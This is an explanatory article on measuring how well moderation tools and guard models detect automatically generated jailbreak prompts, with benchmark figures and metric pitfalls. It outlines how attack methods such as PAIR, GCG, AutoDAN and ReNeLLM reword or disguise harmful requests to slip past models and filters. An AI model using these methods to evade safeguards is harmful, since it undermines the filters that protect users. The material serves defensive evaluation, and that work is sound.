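# How well content moderation tools detect automatically generated jailbreak prompts

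## What are moderation tools and generated jailbreak prompts?

A content moderation tool is a separate system that labels text as harmful or safe. Companies run these tools alongside the large language models in chatbots and similar products because the models sometimes produce content they should withhold, such as weapon instructions or working malware. A jailbreak prompt is a message worded to make a model produce such content. People wrote the early ones by hand and shared them on internet forums. Since 2023, researchers have also published programs that generate them automatically, often using a second language model, so a moderation tool can now receive many versions of the same harmful request. Whether the tool catches them depends on what its developers built it to detect and how much of the original request remains in the text.

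### Before the model, after it, or both

Developers fine-tune the model that answers the user, training it further on chosen examples until it refuses most harmful requests. This refusal behaviour is part of the model itself, so changing it means training the model again. A moderation tool is separate from the model, so an operator can add one, replace it or make it stricter without retraining anything.

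Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, describe a pipeline with a filter at each end. An input filter classifies the user's prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter classifies the model's answer before the user receives it. If either filter flags the text, the system can block it and send a stock apology. Operators may run one filter or both. A few tools use the internal workings of a language model. GradSafe, which Xin and colleagues test, pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and computes the model's gradients, the direction in which training on that pair would push its parameters. It then compares the gradient pattern with the one that jailbreak prompts typically produce.

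An input filter checks only the prompt, so disguising a harmful request can hide it from the filter as well as from the model. An output filter checks the model's answer. If the jailbreak has worked, the answer usually contains the harmful material undisguised, whatever the prompt looked like, but by then the model has already produced it.

*SoK*, a survey of these defences (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), counts a jailbreak as successful only if it defeats both the model's trained refusals and the external tool. Yet most work on jailbreaks, as Xin and colleagues point out, has measured success against the model alone. Similarly, most programs that generate jailbreak prompts keep whatever wording gets an answer from the target model (the model that the prompt is meant to make comply). They don't select for wording that a separate filter would miss, so if a filter does miss it, that is largely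 a by-product.

### Four kinds of tool

The simplest moderation tool to adopt is a moderation API, an online service that classifies text sent to it by a developer's software. OpenAI offers a free one. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model behind it accepts text and images and returns an overall yes-or-no flag. For each of 13 categories, it also returns a flag and a score from 0 to 1 that expresses the model's confidence that the category applies. The categories are kinds of content, including harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts. None covers attempts to manipulate a language model, so the tool can flag a jailbreak prompt only if the prompt's wording still reveals a harmful subject.

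Every tool that produces a score needs a threshold, the value above which an item counts as harmful. A moderation API flags items using the provider's thresholds, but developers can apply their own to the scores. OpenAI recommends treating the scores as signals for the developer's own policy and advises against blocking on them automatically. It also warns that custom thresholds may need recalibrating when it updates the underlying model. When the tool checks a model's output, a refusal that discusses the harmful subject can itself trigger a flag. If the application streams the answer word by word, the scores arrive only after the whole answer has been generated.

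A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard was the early standard, and a more recent example is Qwen3Guard, which the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes. Its developers fine-tuned it from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The main version reads the conversation, written instructions and a list of prohibited categories, then gives a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, plus the category. If the text is a model's answer, it also reports whether the answer was a refusal. A second version classifies an answer piece by piece during generation instead of waiting for the complete text. Eight of Qwen3Guard's nine categories are types of harm. The ninth, "jailbreak", applies only to prompts, on the reasoning that whether an answer is harmful depends on its content, not on how the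 user obtained it.

Qwen3Guard lets the operator choose between two thresholds, both of which the developer fixed through training. Strict mode counts "controversial" content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The Qwen Team noticed that a guard model grew more permissive when its training data contained a larger share of safe examples. It therefore trained pairs of models on different mixes, one inclined to answer "unsafe" and the other "safe", and labelled the items on which they disagreed as controversial.

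A jailbreak detector is a classifier trained to recognize how a prompt tries to steer a model. Many deployed tools instead sort text by the kind of harm it contains, which gives little information about the steering, as Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) observe in *Guarding the Guardrails*. One jailbreak detector is Meta's Prompt Guard 2, whose larger version has only 86 million parameters. It labels a prompt "malicious" if the text explicitly tries to override a model's earlier instructions, and "benign" otherwise. The model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, specifies that the label depends on neither the prompt's harmfulness nor its chance of success. A plain request for bomb-making instructions should therefore be labeled benign, which is correct by Meta's definition, while a joke prompt that orders the model to forget its instructions and talk like a pirate should be labeled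 malicious. A low detection rate on plain harmful prompts is not a failure for such a tool, which Meta presents as a complement to tools that look for harmful content.

Prompt Guard takes a plain string of text, whereas a guard model needs its instructions in a particular format, as Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation explains. It accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard 2* documentation page adds that the tool is for prompts only and that its score is the probability of the "malicious" label. Because there are only two labels, choosing the more likely one is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. Operators can set a different threshold. For one of its published tests, Meta chose the threshold at which the tool wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts.

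The remaining option is to ask an ordinary language model, with no special training for the task, whether a text is harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 moderation systems, tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other general models in this way, giving them all the same instruction. The operator chooses what text the model receives and what form its verdict takes. There is no preset threshold, so the line between harmful and safe depends on the model's general training and the wording of the instruction, and rewording the instruction may well move it. Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge of jailbreak attempts both with and without a list of known techniques in its instructions. For ordinary content moderation, *BELLS-O* also found that the median specialised tool ran about five times faster than the median general model.

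### Plain requests and hand-written jailbreaks

An original harmful prompt is a harmful request stated plainly, before any rewording. One example is "How to shoplift", which OpenAI lists under its illicit category. Researchers keep collections of such prompts for testing. Xin and colleagues merged five of these collections and removed requests with the same meaning, leaving 417 harmful prompts. They matched each with a harmless prompt on the same topic to test whether a filter reacts to the harm or only to the topic.

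A generated jailbreak prompt is a harmful prompt that a model or program has reworded or placed inside other text to get it answered. Because every generated prompt has an original, a researcher can run the same moderation tool on both and attribute any difference in the results to the changes. This comparison is harder with jailbreaks that people share with each other, since they share the surrounding text and each user adds their own request.

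Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compiled the best record of user-shared jailbreak prompts in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts that users had posted on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, most of which contributed only once, but 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, which appears to be more than Prompt Guard 2 accepts in one piece. Shen and colleagues also tested three moderation tools of the time on these prompts. OpenAI's moderation endpoint did best, but it lowered the attack success rate (the share of attacks that draw a harmful answer from the target model) by only 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI has since replaced the model behind that endpoint, but the result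 shows that external filters had trouble with jailbreaks even before generators came into wide use.

### How programs generate them

Automatic methods do in minutes what those forum users did over weeks, and they fall into four families according to what does the writing.

In the first, a language model rewrites the request and learns from the target's refusals. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) describes PAIR, in which an attacker model proposes a prompt, observes the target's reply and revises the prompt. PAIR often succeeds in fewer than twenty attempts. *Tree of Attacks* (2023) describes TAP, which refines candidate prompts in a similar loop and discards unpromising ones before sending them to the target.

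Methods in the second family train a model to add text to the request. The main example is *AdvPrompter* (2024), whose trained generator writes a readable ending for a given request in seconds.

The third kind of attack wraps the request in other text. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2023) introduced ReNeLLM, which uses language models to reword the request and then nest it in a scenario or another task. Xin and colleagues class ReNeLLM with other attacks that conceal the harmful intent, including DrAttack, which splits a request into simpler parts. They put CodeChameleon in a separate class, for attacks that exploit functions and tools, but it also hides the request inside another task, a piece of code to complete.

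In the fourth family, a search program finds the wording that the other three leave to a language model. *AutoDAN* (2023) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of texts and keeps the best performers. GCG, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), searches for a string of tokens that, when added after the request, makes the target more likely to begin with an agreeable reply. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) notes that these strings tend to be gibberish, which a filter can catch by measuring how improbable the text is as language. Wang and colleagues regard such filters as useful only against GCG and similar methods. AutoDAN was designed to produce readable prompts in order to evade these filters.

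For a moderation tool, the most important difference between jailbreak methods is whether they keep the original wording of the request. GCG and AdvPrompter keep it and attach extra text, so a tool that flags the plain request receives the same words again. ReNeLLM, DrAttack and CodeChameleon change the wording by design. PAIR and TAP belong with these, though less strictly, because their attacker model writes a new prompt for a given harmful aim and may keep or drop the original phrasing, depending on what the target lets through. AutoDAN mutates a jailbreak prompt written by a person, which suggests that the request usually survives, but its free rewriting means this isn't guaranteed.

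Waibl and colleagues deliberately left generated prompts out of their benchmark because a prompt found by searching against one target model is tied to that model. A target that is easy to jailbreak will yield mild prompts after a round or two, while a more resistant one may force the generator to disguise its requests more heavily, so a filter's score on the resulting collection reflects the target as well as the filter. This is a reasonable objection, but some generated prompts work on other models too. The strings that GCG found on small open models worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude in 2023, and PAIR's prompts also transferred between models. Leaving out generated prompts would also exclude the attacks that are easiest to produce in bulk. It is more practical to include them and state, for every rate, which method wrote the prompts and against which target.

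## How is a detection rate calculated?

A detection rate is the number of harmful items a moderation tool flags divided by the total number of harmful items it receives. Studies differ in what they count as an item and as a flag. The rate does not measure how often the tool flags harmless text, so studies need to report at least one other figure with it.

### The formulas

Suppose a researcher sends *H* harmful prompts through a pipeline with an input filter and an output filter. The input filter flags *P* of the prompts, the output filter flags *A* of the answers, and in *M* cases neither filter flags anything. The researcher also sends *B* benign prompts, of which the input filter flags *F*. Xin and colleagues calculate their rates from these counts.

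| Rate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Input detection rate | flagged harmful prompts ÷ all harmful requests | *P* / *H* |
| Output detection rate | flagged answers ÷ all harmful requests | *A* / *H* |
| Pass rate | requests flagged at neither end ÷ all harmful requests | *M* / *H* |
| False-positive rate | flagged benign prompts ÷ all benign prompts | *F* / *B* |
| Precision | flagged harmful prompts ÷ all flagged prompts | *P* / (*P* + *F*) |

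Many papers call the detection rate "recall". Recall is best read alongside precision because a tool can do well on one and badly on the other. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, points out that a model can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. Xin and colleagues found the opposite failure when they tested the first version of Prompt Guard. It flagged practically all of both their 417 plain harmful prompts and their 417 benign ones, which gives a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 50%, no better than flagging every prompt.

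The attack success rate has the same denominator, *H*, but its numerator is the number of answers that a judge, usually another language model, labels harmful. This calculation doesn't include filter results. Xin and colleagues define a successful jailbreak as one that gets past both filters and draws a harmful answer, but their tables list the pass rate and the attack success rate in separate columns. The share of requests that meet both conditions can't exceed the lower of the two rates, and it may be much smaller.

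### When harmful prompts are rare

Precision depends on how common harmful prompts are. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter detects 90% of the harmful prompts and has a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags 90 harmful prompts and 4,995 of the 99,900 benign ones. Precision is 90 / 5,085, or 1.8%, and an operator who reviewed every flagged prompt would read more than 55 benign prompts for each harmful one.

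The general formula uses *h* for the share of prompts that are harmful, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate:

precision = *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

When *h* is small, precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate, *f*. In the example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases precision only to 2.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% instead increases it to 47%.

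Published test sets mostly hide this effect because they contain far more attacks than real traffic is likely to. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of tools that search an AI agent's activity log for signs of hijacking. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They then calculated how one of their own detectors would perform if 2% of sessions were attacks. The detector did respectably on a standard measure, with an 88% chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless session, but at the 2% rate its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. The same arithmetic applies to jailbreak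 prompts, although this study used logs of tool use.

Even a good guard model can have low precision when harmful prompts are rare. On Xin and colleagues' plain prompts, half of them harmful, Llama Guard had a detection rate of 96%, a false-positive rate of 6% and a precision of 94%. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the same two rates would give a precision of about 1.6%. Precision in everyday use would probably be higher than that, since their benign prompts were deliberately close in topic to the harmful ones (a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, for example) and ordinary traffic is easier to classify. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) compares detectors at a fixed, low false-positive rate because benign prompts often dominate real traffic, and even a modest rate of false alarms can make a safeguard unusable.

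### Two filters in a row

The two detection rates alone are not enough to calculate the pass rate. In another invented example, the input filter catches 60% of attacks and the output filter catches 50%. The input filter therefore misses 40 attacks in every 100. The pass rate is 0 if the output filter catches all 40 of those, and 40% if it misses them all. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, which is correct only if the filters' misses are independent, meaning that an attack that evades the first filter is just as likely as any other to evade the second.

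If *d* is the input detection rate and *o* is the output detection rate, the pass rate is at most the smaller of 1 − *d* and 1 − *o*, and at least 1 − *d* − *o* (or zero, if that is negative).

A prompt check and an answer check often don't miss independently. Xin and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation API for both, and it flagged 71% of the TAP prompts written against the open model Mistral-7B and 34% of the answers. If the misses were independent, 19% of attempts would pass both checks. The measured rate was 28%, close to the maximum of 29%, the share of prompts that went unflagged. One likely reason is that the same tool ran both checks, so a subject outside its categories goes unflagged in both. Two different tools might share fewer misses, though that would need measuring.

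The limits also help check published figures. For PAIR prompts written against GPT-4o, Xin and colleagues report an input detection rate of 99% and a pass rate of 29% for Prompt Guard. If the filter flags 99% of the prompts, at most 1% can pass, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

### Which attempts count

Most jailbreak attempts against a well-trained model fail, so a detection rate calculated over all attempts gives a filter credit for stopping many prompts that would have failed anyway. Researchers can instead calculate the rate over only the attempts that drew a harmful answer. This limits the test to the prompts that matter, but the sample then depends on the target model and the judge, which can make a filter look worse. Xin and colleagues report every attempt in their tables and only the successful attacks on Mistral-7B in a separate chart. They found that two Llama models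 resisted most of the attacks, and that the prompts and answers from the few successes tended to be harder to detect.

The number of tries also matters. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are between unlike quantities, because some studies give each request one attempt while others make several and keep the best. They liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. If tries were independent, an attack that works 5% of the time on a single try would work at least once in ten tries 40% of the time. Similarly, a filter that flags 90% of individual prompts would miss at least one of ten independent rewrites 65% of the time. The real figure will differ because rewrites of one request are seldom independent, but a detection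 rate per prompt still can't be used as a detection rate per attacker.

Chouldechova and colleagues separate this problem from a second one, whether the measurement is valid. A judge stands in for an expert's decision about what counts as harmful, and some judges are very crude, such as a program that looks for particular strings of words. In any study that samples only "successful" attacks, the judge's mistakes affect which attacks are included.

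### Refusals and missing verdicts

When the target model refuses a request, its answer is harmless and an output filter should not flag it. The output detection rate still includes that request in the denominator, so the filter's correct decision counts as a miss. For example, DeepInception, a method that places the request inside nested fictional scenes, had an attack success rate of zero against Qwen2.5-7B. OpenAI's moderation API flagged 73% of the prompts and none of the answers, so Xin and colleagues list a pass rate of 27% even though the attack never succeeded.

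Refusals also make output rates hard to compare between target models. PAIR succeeded in 25% of attempts against Llama-2-7B and 94% against Mistral-7B. An output filter that flagged every harmful answer and nothing else would therefore score 25% on the first model and 94% on the second. OpenAI's API scored 2% and 78%, so refusals account for much of the gap. However, the API evidently also missed most of Llama-2's harmful answers.

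Sometimes the moderation tool gives no clear verdict. Waibl and colleagues exclude these cases, so their rates measure how often a tool is right when it answers. This makes little difference for most tools, but the open model gpt-oss-20b, used as a filter, gave no verdict on about a fifth of their plain prompts. With Claude models, Anthropic's safety classifier sometimes stopped the response before the model could give a verdict. Waibl and colleagues count these stops as "harmful" verdicts, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a false-positive rate of 14.4% on their jailbreak sets, compared with 3.5% if the stops were excluded.

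The same problem is worse for tools with three possible verdicts, such as Qwen3Guard, which has a "controversial" label. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence that can allow a text, deny it or refer it onward. In a single run, the detection rate was 94.77% or 0.80%, and the false-positive rate 11.70% or 1.51%, depending only on how the researchers counted referrals.

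### Whether the prompt is still harmful

When a program rewrites a harmful request, the new prompt may no longer be harmful. It may change the subject or ask for something so mild that any model could answer it. If a study still counts that prompt as harmful, a tool that correctly lets it through gets a lower detection rate. Suppose 20 of 100 generated prompts are no longer harmful, and a tool flags 72 of the other 80 and none of the 20. The study would report a detection rate of 72%, even though the tool caught 90% of the harmful prompts.

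*WildTeaming at Scale* guards against this with two classifiers, one that discards rewrites that have left the original topic and one that discards those that have become low-risk. The checks were meant to make attacks more efficient, but their effect also hints at how common the problem is. Against the open model Vicuna-7B, using both checks cut the average number of attempts before a success from 3.64 to 2.46, which suggests that a fair share of the unfiltered rewrites were off-topic or low-risk. Waibl and colleagues also filtered their model-written jailbreaks automatically, and dropped 74 translations into less common languages that still failed their quality audit after five attempts.

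A harmless request can use jailbreak wording, as when a cooking question is placed inside an elaborate role-play. Waibl and colleagues label such a prompt benign because they test for harmful intent, but it can count as malicious under Meta's definition for Prompt Guard 2. Flagging it can therefore be a false positive under the first definition and a correct detection under the second. Neither label is mistaken, but false-positive rates from studies that label such prompts differently aren't directly comparable.

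### The target and the size of the sample

Prompts written against one target model may be easier to detect than prompts written by the same method against another. Waibl and colleagues excluded prompts tuned to a particular target because of this concern, and Xin and colleagues' figures for PAIR support it. For the same requests, Llama Guard flagged 87% of the PAIR prompts written against Mistral-7B but 38% of those written against GPT-4o. An average over several targets would hide this spread, and a figure from a single target could fall anywhere within it.

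Small samples add statistical uncertainty. Waibl and colleagues used 300 benign prompts in their test of ordinary moderation, and several tools flagged none of them. They calculate that a tool with no false alarms in 300 prompts could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, the invented service with 100,000 prompts would have about 1,300 false flags.

How much a study can establish depends mostly on how many different harmful requests its prompts were built from. One of Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak sets contains 9,069 prompts, all built from just ten harmful requests and one benign one. Variants of one request tend to be flagged or missed together, so each new variant adds little information. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. In this set it was about 53, which makes the 8,000 or so harmful prompts equivalent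 to roughly 150 independent ones. In their other jailbreak set, which applies nine kinds of rewriting to each of 620 harmful requests, the typical design effect was only 1.8.

### The generator's fingerprint

A subtler distortion arises when the model that wrote the test prompts is related to the model that classifies them. Waibl and colleagues discovered this by accident. Of the 1,100 harmful prompts in their test of plain requests, 380 came from an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and people had written or collected the rest. In the first run, Ministral 3B, a small general model from the French company Mistral AI, detected about 97% of the harmful prompts and beat every other tool by a wide margin. The researchers suspected that the generator's writing contained a statistical regularity that a related model responds to but a human reader would not notice.

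To test this, they built a paraphraser from a model that was not one of the tools being evaluated. They took about 7,000 prompts written by people, had the Mistral generator rephrase each one in three ways, and trained the paraphraser to turn the rephrased versions back into the originals. Then they ran the 380 synthetic prompts through it and repeated the evaluation. Ministral 3B's detection rate fell from 97% to 94%, while no other filter's score changed much. If paraphrasing had simply made the prompts vaguer, the other scores should have dropped too. Because only about a third of the harmful prompts had changed, the overall drop of three points corresponds to a drop of roughly nine points on the prompts that changed.

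The evidence for a fingerprint is good but comes from only one filter. The final results include three other systems built on Mistral models. Belonging to the same model family might have raised their scores too, but Waibl and colleagues report no comparable drop for any of them. The researchers also compared how often each tool detected the paraphrased prompts with how often it detected the human-written and collected ones. Across 24 tools, the paraphrased prompts were slightly easier to detect, by a median of 2.8 percentage points, and the gaps for the Mistral family, from 1.2 to 4.9 points, were not unusual. However, each gap has a margin of error of three to six points, so a weak fingerprint could remain.

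Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the two widest gaps in the same comparison. Their detection rates were 19.6 and 12.2 points higher on the synthetic prompts than on the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 had selected the best synthetic prompts from a larger pool, though it hadn't written them. Waibl and colleagues can't rule out that it tended to select prompts that Claude models can easily recognise.

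Generated jailbreak prompts carry the same risk, since one language model often writes them and another often screens them. *WildTeaming at Scale*, for instance, uses Mixtral (another Mistral model) and GPT-4 to write its attacks. If a filter belongs to the same model family as the generator, a high detection rate is somewhat suspect until the filter does about as well on prompts from a second generator.

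### A fair comparison

To measure how rewriting affects detection, a researcher has to test a tool on the same requests in plain and rewritten form, after checking that the rewritten versions still ask for the harmful thing. Pairing the results also makes the statistics more sensitive. Waibl and colleagues compare two tools using a test that counts only the prompts on which the tools disagree. Qwen3Guard flagged 34 harmful prompts that another guard model, PolyGuard, missed, and missed 12 that PolyGuard flagged. This difference was statistically significant, although the margins of error around the tools' overall rates overlap. The same test can compare one tool's results on two versions of each prompt.

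The threshold must also stay the same, or the effect of changing it could be mistaken for an effect of the wording. For a general model used as a filter, this means keeping the instruction fixed. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four instructions for one such model on attacks planted in material that a model reads. Detection ranged from 11%, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false-positive rate of 18.9%. Comparing different tools instead requires matching their false-positive rates, because a score of 0.5 from one classifier may not be equivalent to 0.5 from another. This is harder with general models, because each instruction yields a single pair of rates and there is no threshold to adjust.

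Finally, the benign prompts need the same form as the harmful ones. A tool might flag 60% of plain harmful prompts and 95% of the same prompts after rewriting. If it also flags 90% of harmless requests rewritten in the same way, it is mostly detecting the rewriting, and the 95% is very little evidence that it can recognise a harmful request.

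## How well do the tools detect plain harmful prompts in each category?

The best moderation tools flag about 95% of plain harmful prompts and almost no benign ones. Others miss a quarter or more, mostly in particular categories, so a tool can flag nearly every request for help with violence but miss most requests for help with a scam. These rates are the baseline for generated jailbreak prompts, because if a tool misses the plain request, missing a rewritten version is no evidence that the rewriting helped it evade detection.

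### Overall rates

Waibl and colleagues tested 24 tools on 1,400 plain prompts, 100 in each of 11 harm categories plus 300 benign ones. Of the 1,100 harmful prompts, 380 are the model-written ones described earlier, 300 are the researchers' own, and 420 come from existing safety datasets. Two of the researchers approved every prompt and kept only those that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. The prompts are short, direct and almost entirely in English.

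The results barely changed across five runs of the whole set. The main uncertainty comes from the number of prompts, which leaves a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way for the best tools and about 3 points for those near 70%. The table shows the best tools, the weakest and a few in between.

| Tool | Kind | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% |
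| gpt-oss-120b | general model | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | guard model | 93.1% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3B | general model | 92.9% | 1.7% |
| Lakera Guard | commercial service | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | general model | 89.5% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI moderation API | moderation API | 74.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general model | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% |
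| Claude Haiku 4.5 | general model | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | general model | 61.9% | 0.2% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | moderation API | 52.9% | 1.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% |

Qwen3Guard's lead over gpt-oss-120b and Ministral 3B is not statistically significant, so neither guard models nor general models have a clear advantage at the top. Both kinds also appear near the bottom. The low scores for Azure and gpt-oss-20b need some caution because Azure's comes from a single run and gpt-oss-20b's excludes the many prompts on which it gave no verdict.

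OpenAI's API and Llama Guard 4 both missed more harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard and flagged more benign ones, so a trade-off between detection and false positives doesn't explain their low detection rates. The two Claude models flagged no benign prompts, and a longer instruction made Sonnet stricter, as described below. Lakera Guard flagged a fifth of the benign prompts, although these were everyday requests chosen to be unmistakably harmless.

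Qwen3Guard ranks first in strict mode, with a detection rate of 94.9%. In loose mode, which treats its "controversial" label as safe, the rate falls to 82.3% and it would rank seventeenth. Strict mode produced no false positives in this test, partly because Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline prompts, where a strict setting is most likely to flag something harmless.

Hosted tools' scores can also change over time. GPT-5.2's detection rate was 4.3 percentage points lower than in a run about six months earlier, and the researchers could not find the reason. Over the same period, Lakera Guard's false-positive rate rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because the company updated the product.

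### Why the 2025 results were so much worse

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), the predecessor of this benchmark, reached a much more negative conclusion. In early 2025, it tested several commercial and open-source tools on 990 prompts without jailbreak wording, a third harmful, a third borderline and a third benign. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard flagged none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). No tool exceeded 80% in every category. General models did much better when simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

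Much of the difference between the two tests comes from the choice of tools. Prompt Guard is designed to detect jailbreaks, so a 0% detection rate on plain requests is roughly what one would expect. Mariaccia and colleagues knew this but tested it on plain prompts anyway, reasoning that a filter in real use has to handle every kind of misuse. Their result is a fair warning to operators who install only a jailbreak detector, but it is weak evidence about tools built to recognise harmful subjects. In the newer benchmark, the researchers ran nearly every specialised tool only on its primary task.

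Llama Guard 4 is the most useful link between the two tests because both include it as a content filter. In the 2025 test, it did worse than every general model. In the newer test, it beat two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-20b, but that test used different general models, so the result doesn't show that Llama Guard improved. The larger change is that stronger guard models have become available. Qwen3Guard and several similar tools now match the best general models on plain prompts. For this task, that makes it hard to defend the 2025 researchers' claim that detecting misuse requires the broad abilities of a general model.

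### Rates by category

Some of the 11 categories are much harder to detect than others. The next table gives each category's average detection rate across all 24 tools, hardest first, followed by the rates of four individual tools. "Integrity" is short for Waibl and colleagues' Integrity & Quality category, which covers academic cheating, plagiarism, false credentials and spam. "Manipulation" includes scams, phishing, misinformation and psychological abuse.

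| Category | Average | Qwen3Guard 8B | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI API | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 66% | 88% | 47% | 47% | 21% |
| Hate speech | 73% | 85% | 42% | 76% | 90% |
| Manipulation | 74% | 93% | 50% | 38% | 26% |
| Privacy | 76% | 93% | 69% | 46% | 13% |
| Self-harm | 78% | 91% | 64% | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber | 86% | 99% | 86% | 90% | 7% |
| Sexual content | 87% | 100% | 80% | 68% | 93% |
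| Illegal activities | 87% | 98% | 84% | 84% | 29% |
| Physical harm | 90% | 98% | 87% | 95% | 74% |
| CBRN | 91% | 100% | 77% | 88% | 51% |
| Harm to minors | 91% | 99% | 87% | 95% | 88% |

Each category has 100 prompts, so each detection rate has a margin of error of up to about 9 or 10 percentage points either way. The 3-point difference between Llama Guard 4's rates on integrity (47%) and manipulation (50%) could easily be chance, but Azure's rates of 7% on cyber and 93% on sexual content are much too far apart for that.

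An overall detection rate is an average of the category rates, weighted by how common each category is among the harmful prompts:

overall rate = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here, *w* is a category's share of the harmful prompts and *d* is the tool's detection rate in that category. Suppose a test has ten categories of equal size, and a tool detects 95% of the prompts in six of them and 15% in the other four. Its overall rate is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 15% = 63%, which doesn't show that the tool catches nearly every prompt in six categories but misses most of them in the other four.

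Azure's detection rate averages 87% on hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, physical harm and harm to minors, but only 25% on the other six categories. Its overall average of 53% is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects prompts in either group.

The weights also matter when an operator applies a published rate to a particular service. Waibl and colleagues weighted every category equally, but real users' harmful requests won't be spread evenly. If the harmful requests on a service were split equally between integrity, manipulation and privacy, the category rates above imply that OpenAI's API would detect about 44% of them. If they were split equally between physical harm, cyber and harm to minors, it would detect about 93%. Qwen3Guard's rate would change only from 91% to 99%. A tool with similar rates across categories is therefore easier to trust when the operator doesn't know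 what users will ask for.

The researchers count 30 blind spots, which they define as categories where a tool scores at least 20 points below its own overall rate, across their tests of prompts and of model answers. Integrity accounts for 12 and manipulation for 7. Most of the blind spots in these two categories are in guard models and moderation services. The general models' blind spots are mostly in other categories: Claude Haiku 4.5 on self-harm (38%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 on self-harm (53%) and privacy (49%), and GPT-5.2 on hate speech (64%) and self-harm (67%).

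Because this definition compares each category with the tool's own overall rate, it can miss a tool that detects little in any category. ShieldGemma flagged 3% of the hate speech prompts and none of the cyber or privacy prompts, but it has no blind spots by this definition because its overall rate on prompts is 18.3%, and no category can score 20 points below that.

### Why a tool misses a category

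The simplest reason for a low detection rate is that the tool's policy doesn't cover the category. Azure's service scores text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and it did well on these subjects. It has no general category for hacking or stalking, so the prompts it missed on cyber (where it detected 7%) and privacy (13%) are not really errors by the tool's own standard. None of the 13 categories in OpenAI's API is devoted to privacy, deception or academic dishonesty, and its three lowest rates are on those subjects. Its illicit category presumably catches some of these prompts, such as those that ask how to commit an obvious crime.

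A tool's policy can also cover a subject but define it more narrowly than the benchmark does. One of the published examples for integrity asks how to steal a colleague's ideas, which is dishonest, but a policy that prohibits help with crimes might well allow it. An example for sexual content asks how to avoid being recognised at a group sex event, which is legal for adults in many places. A tool that lets such prompts through may be applying its policy correctly, and the benchmark then counts a miss only because its own policy is different.

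Hate speech is different because most of the prompts are statements rather than requests. A tool that checks for requests for help with something harmful may miss an insulting claim about disabled people. That may be why GPT-5.2 and Llama Guard 4 do badly on this category, while Azure, whose categories resemble those of social media moderation, does well.

A tool may miss a harmful prompt because the user's intent is unclear or because the tool's policy leaves out the subject. Comparing results for prompts and answers helps to tell these causes apart. Waibl and colleagues had an uncensored model write a harmful answer to every harmful prompt except hate speech, then used the tools to classify the answers. An explicit answer should make the harm easier to recognise if the intent was unclear, but should help much less if the policy leaves out the subject.

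| Tool and category | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, self-harm | 38% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, manipulation | 49% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2, self-harm | 67% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 4, self-harm | 64% | 89% |
| Llama Guard 4, manipulation | 50% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 4, integrity | 47% | 43% |
| OpenAI API, privacy | 46% | 72% |
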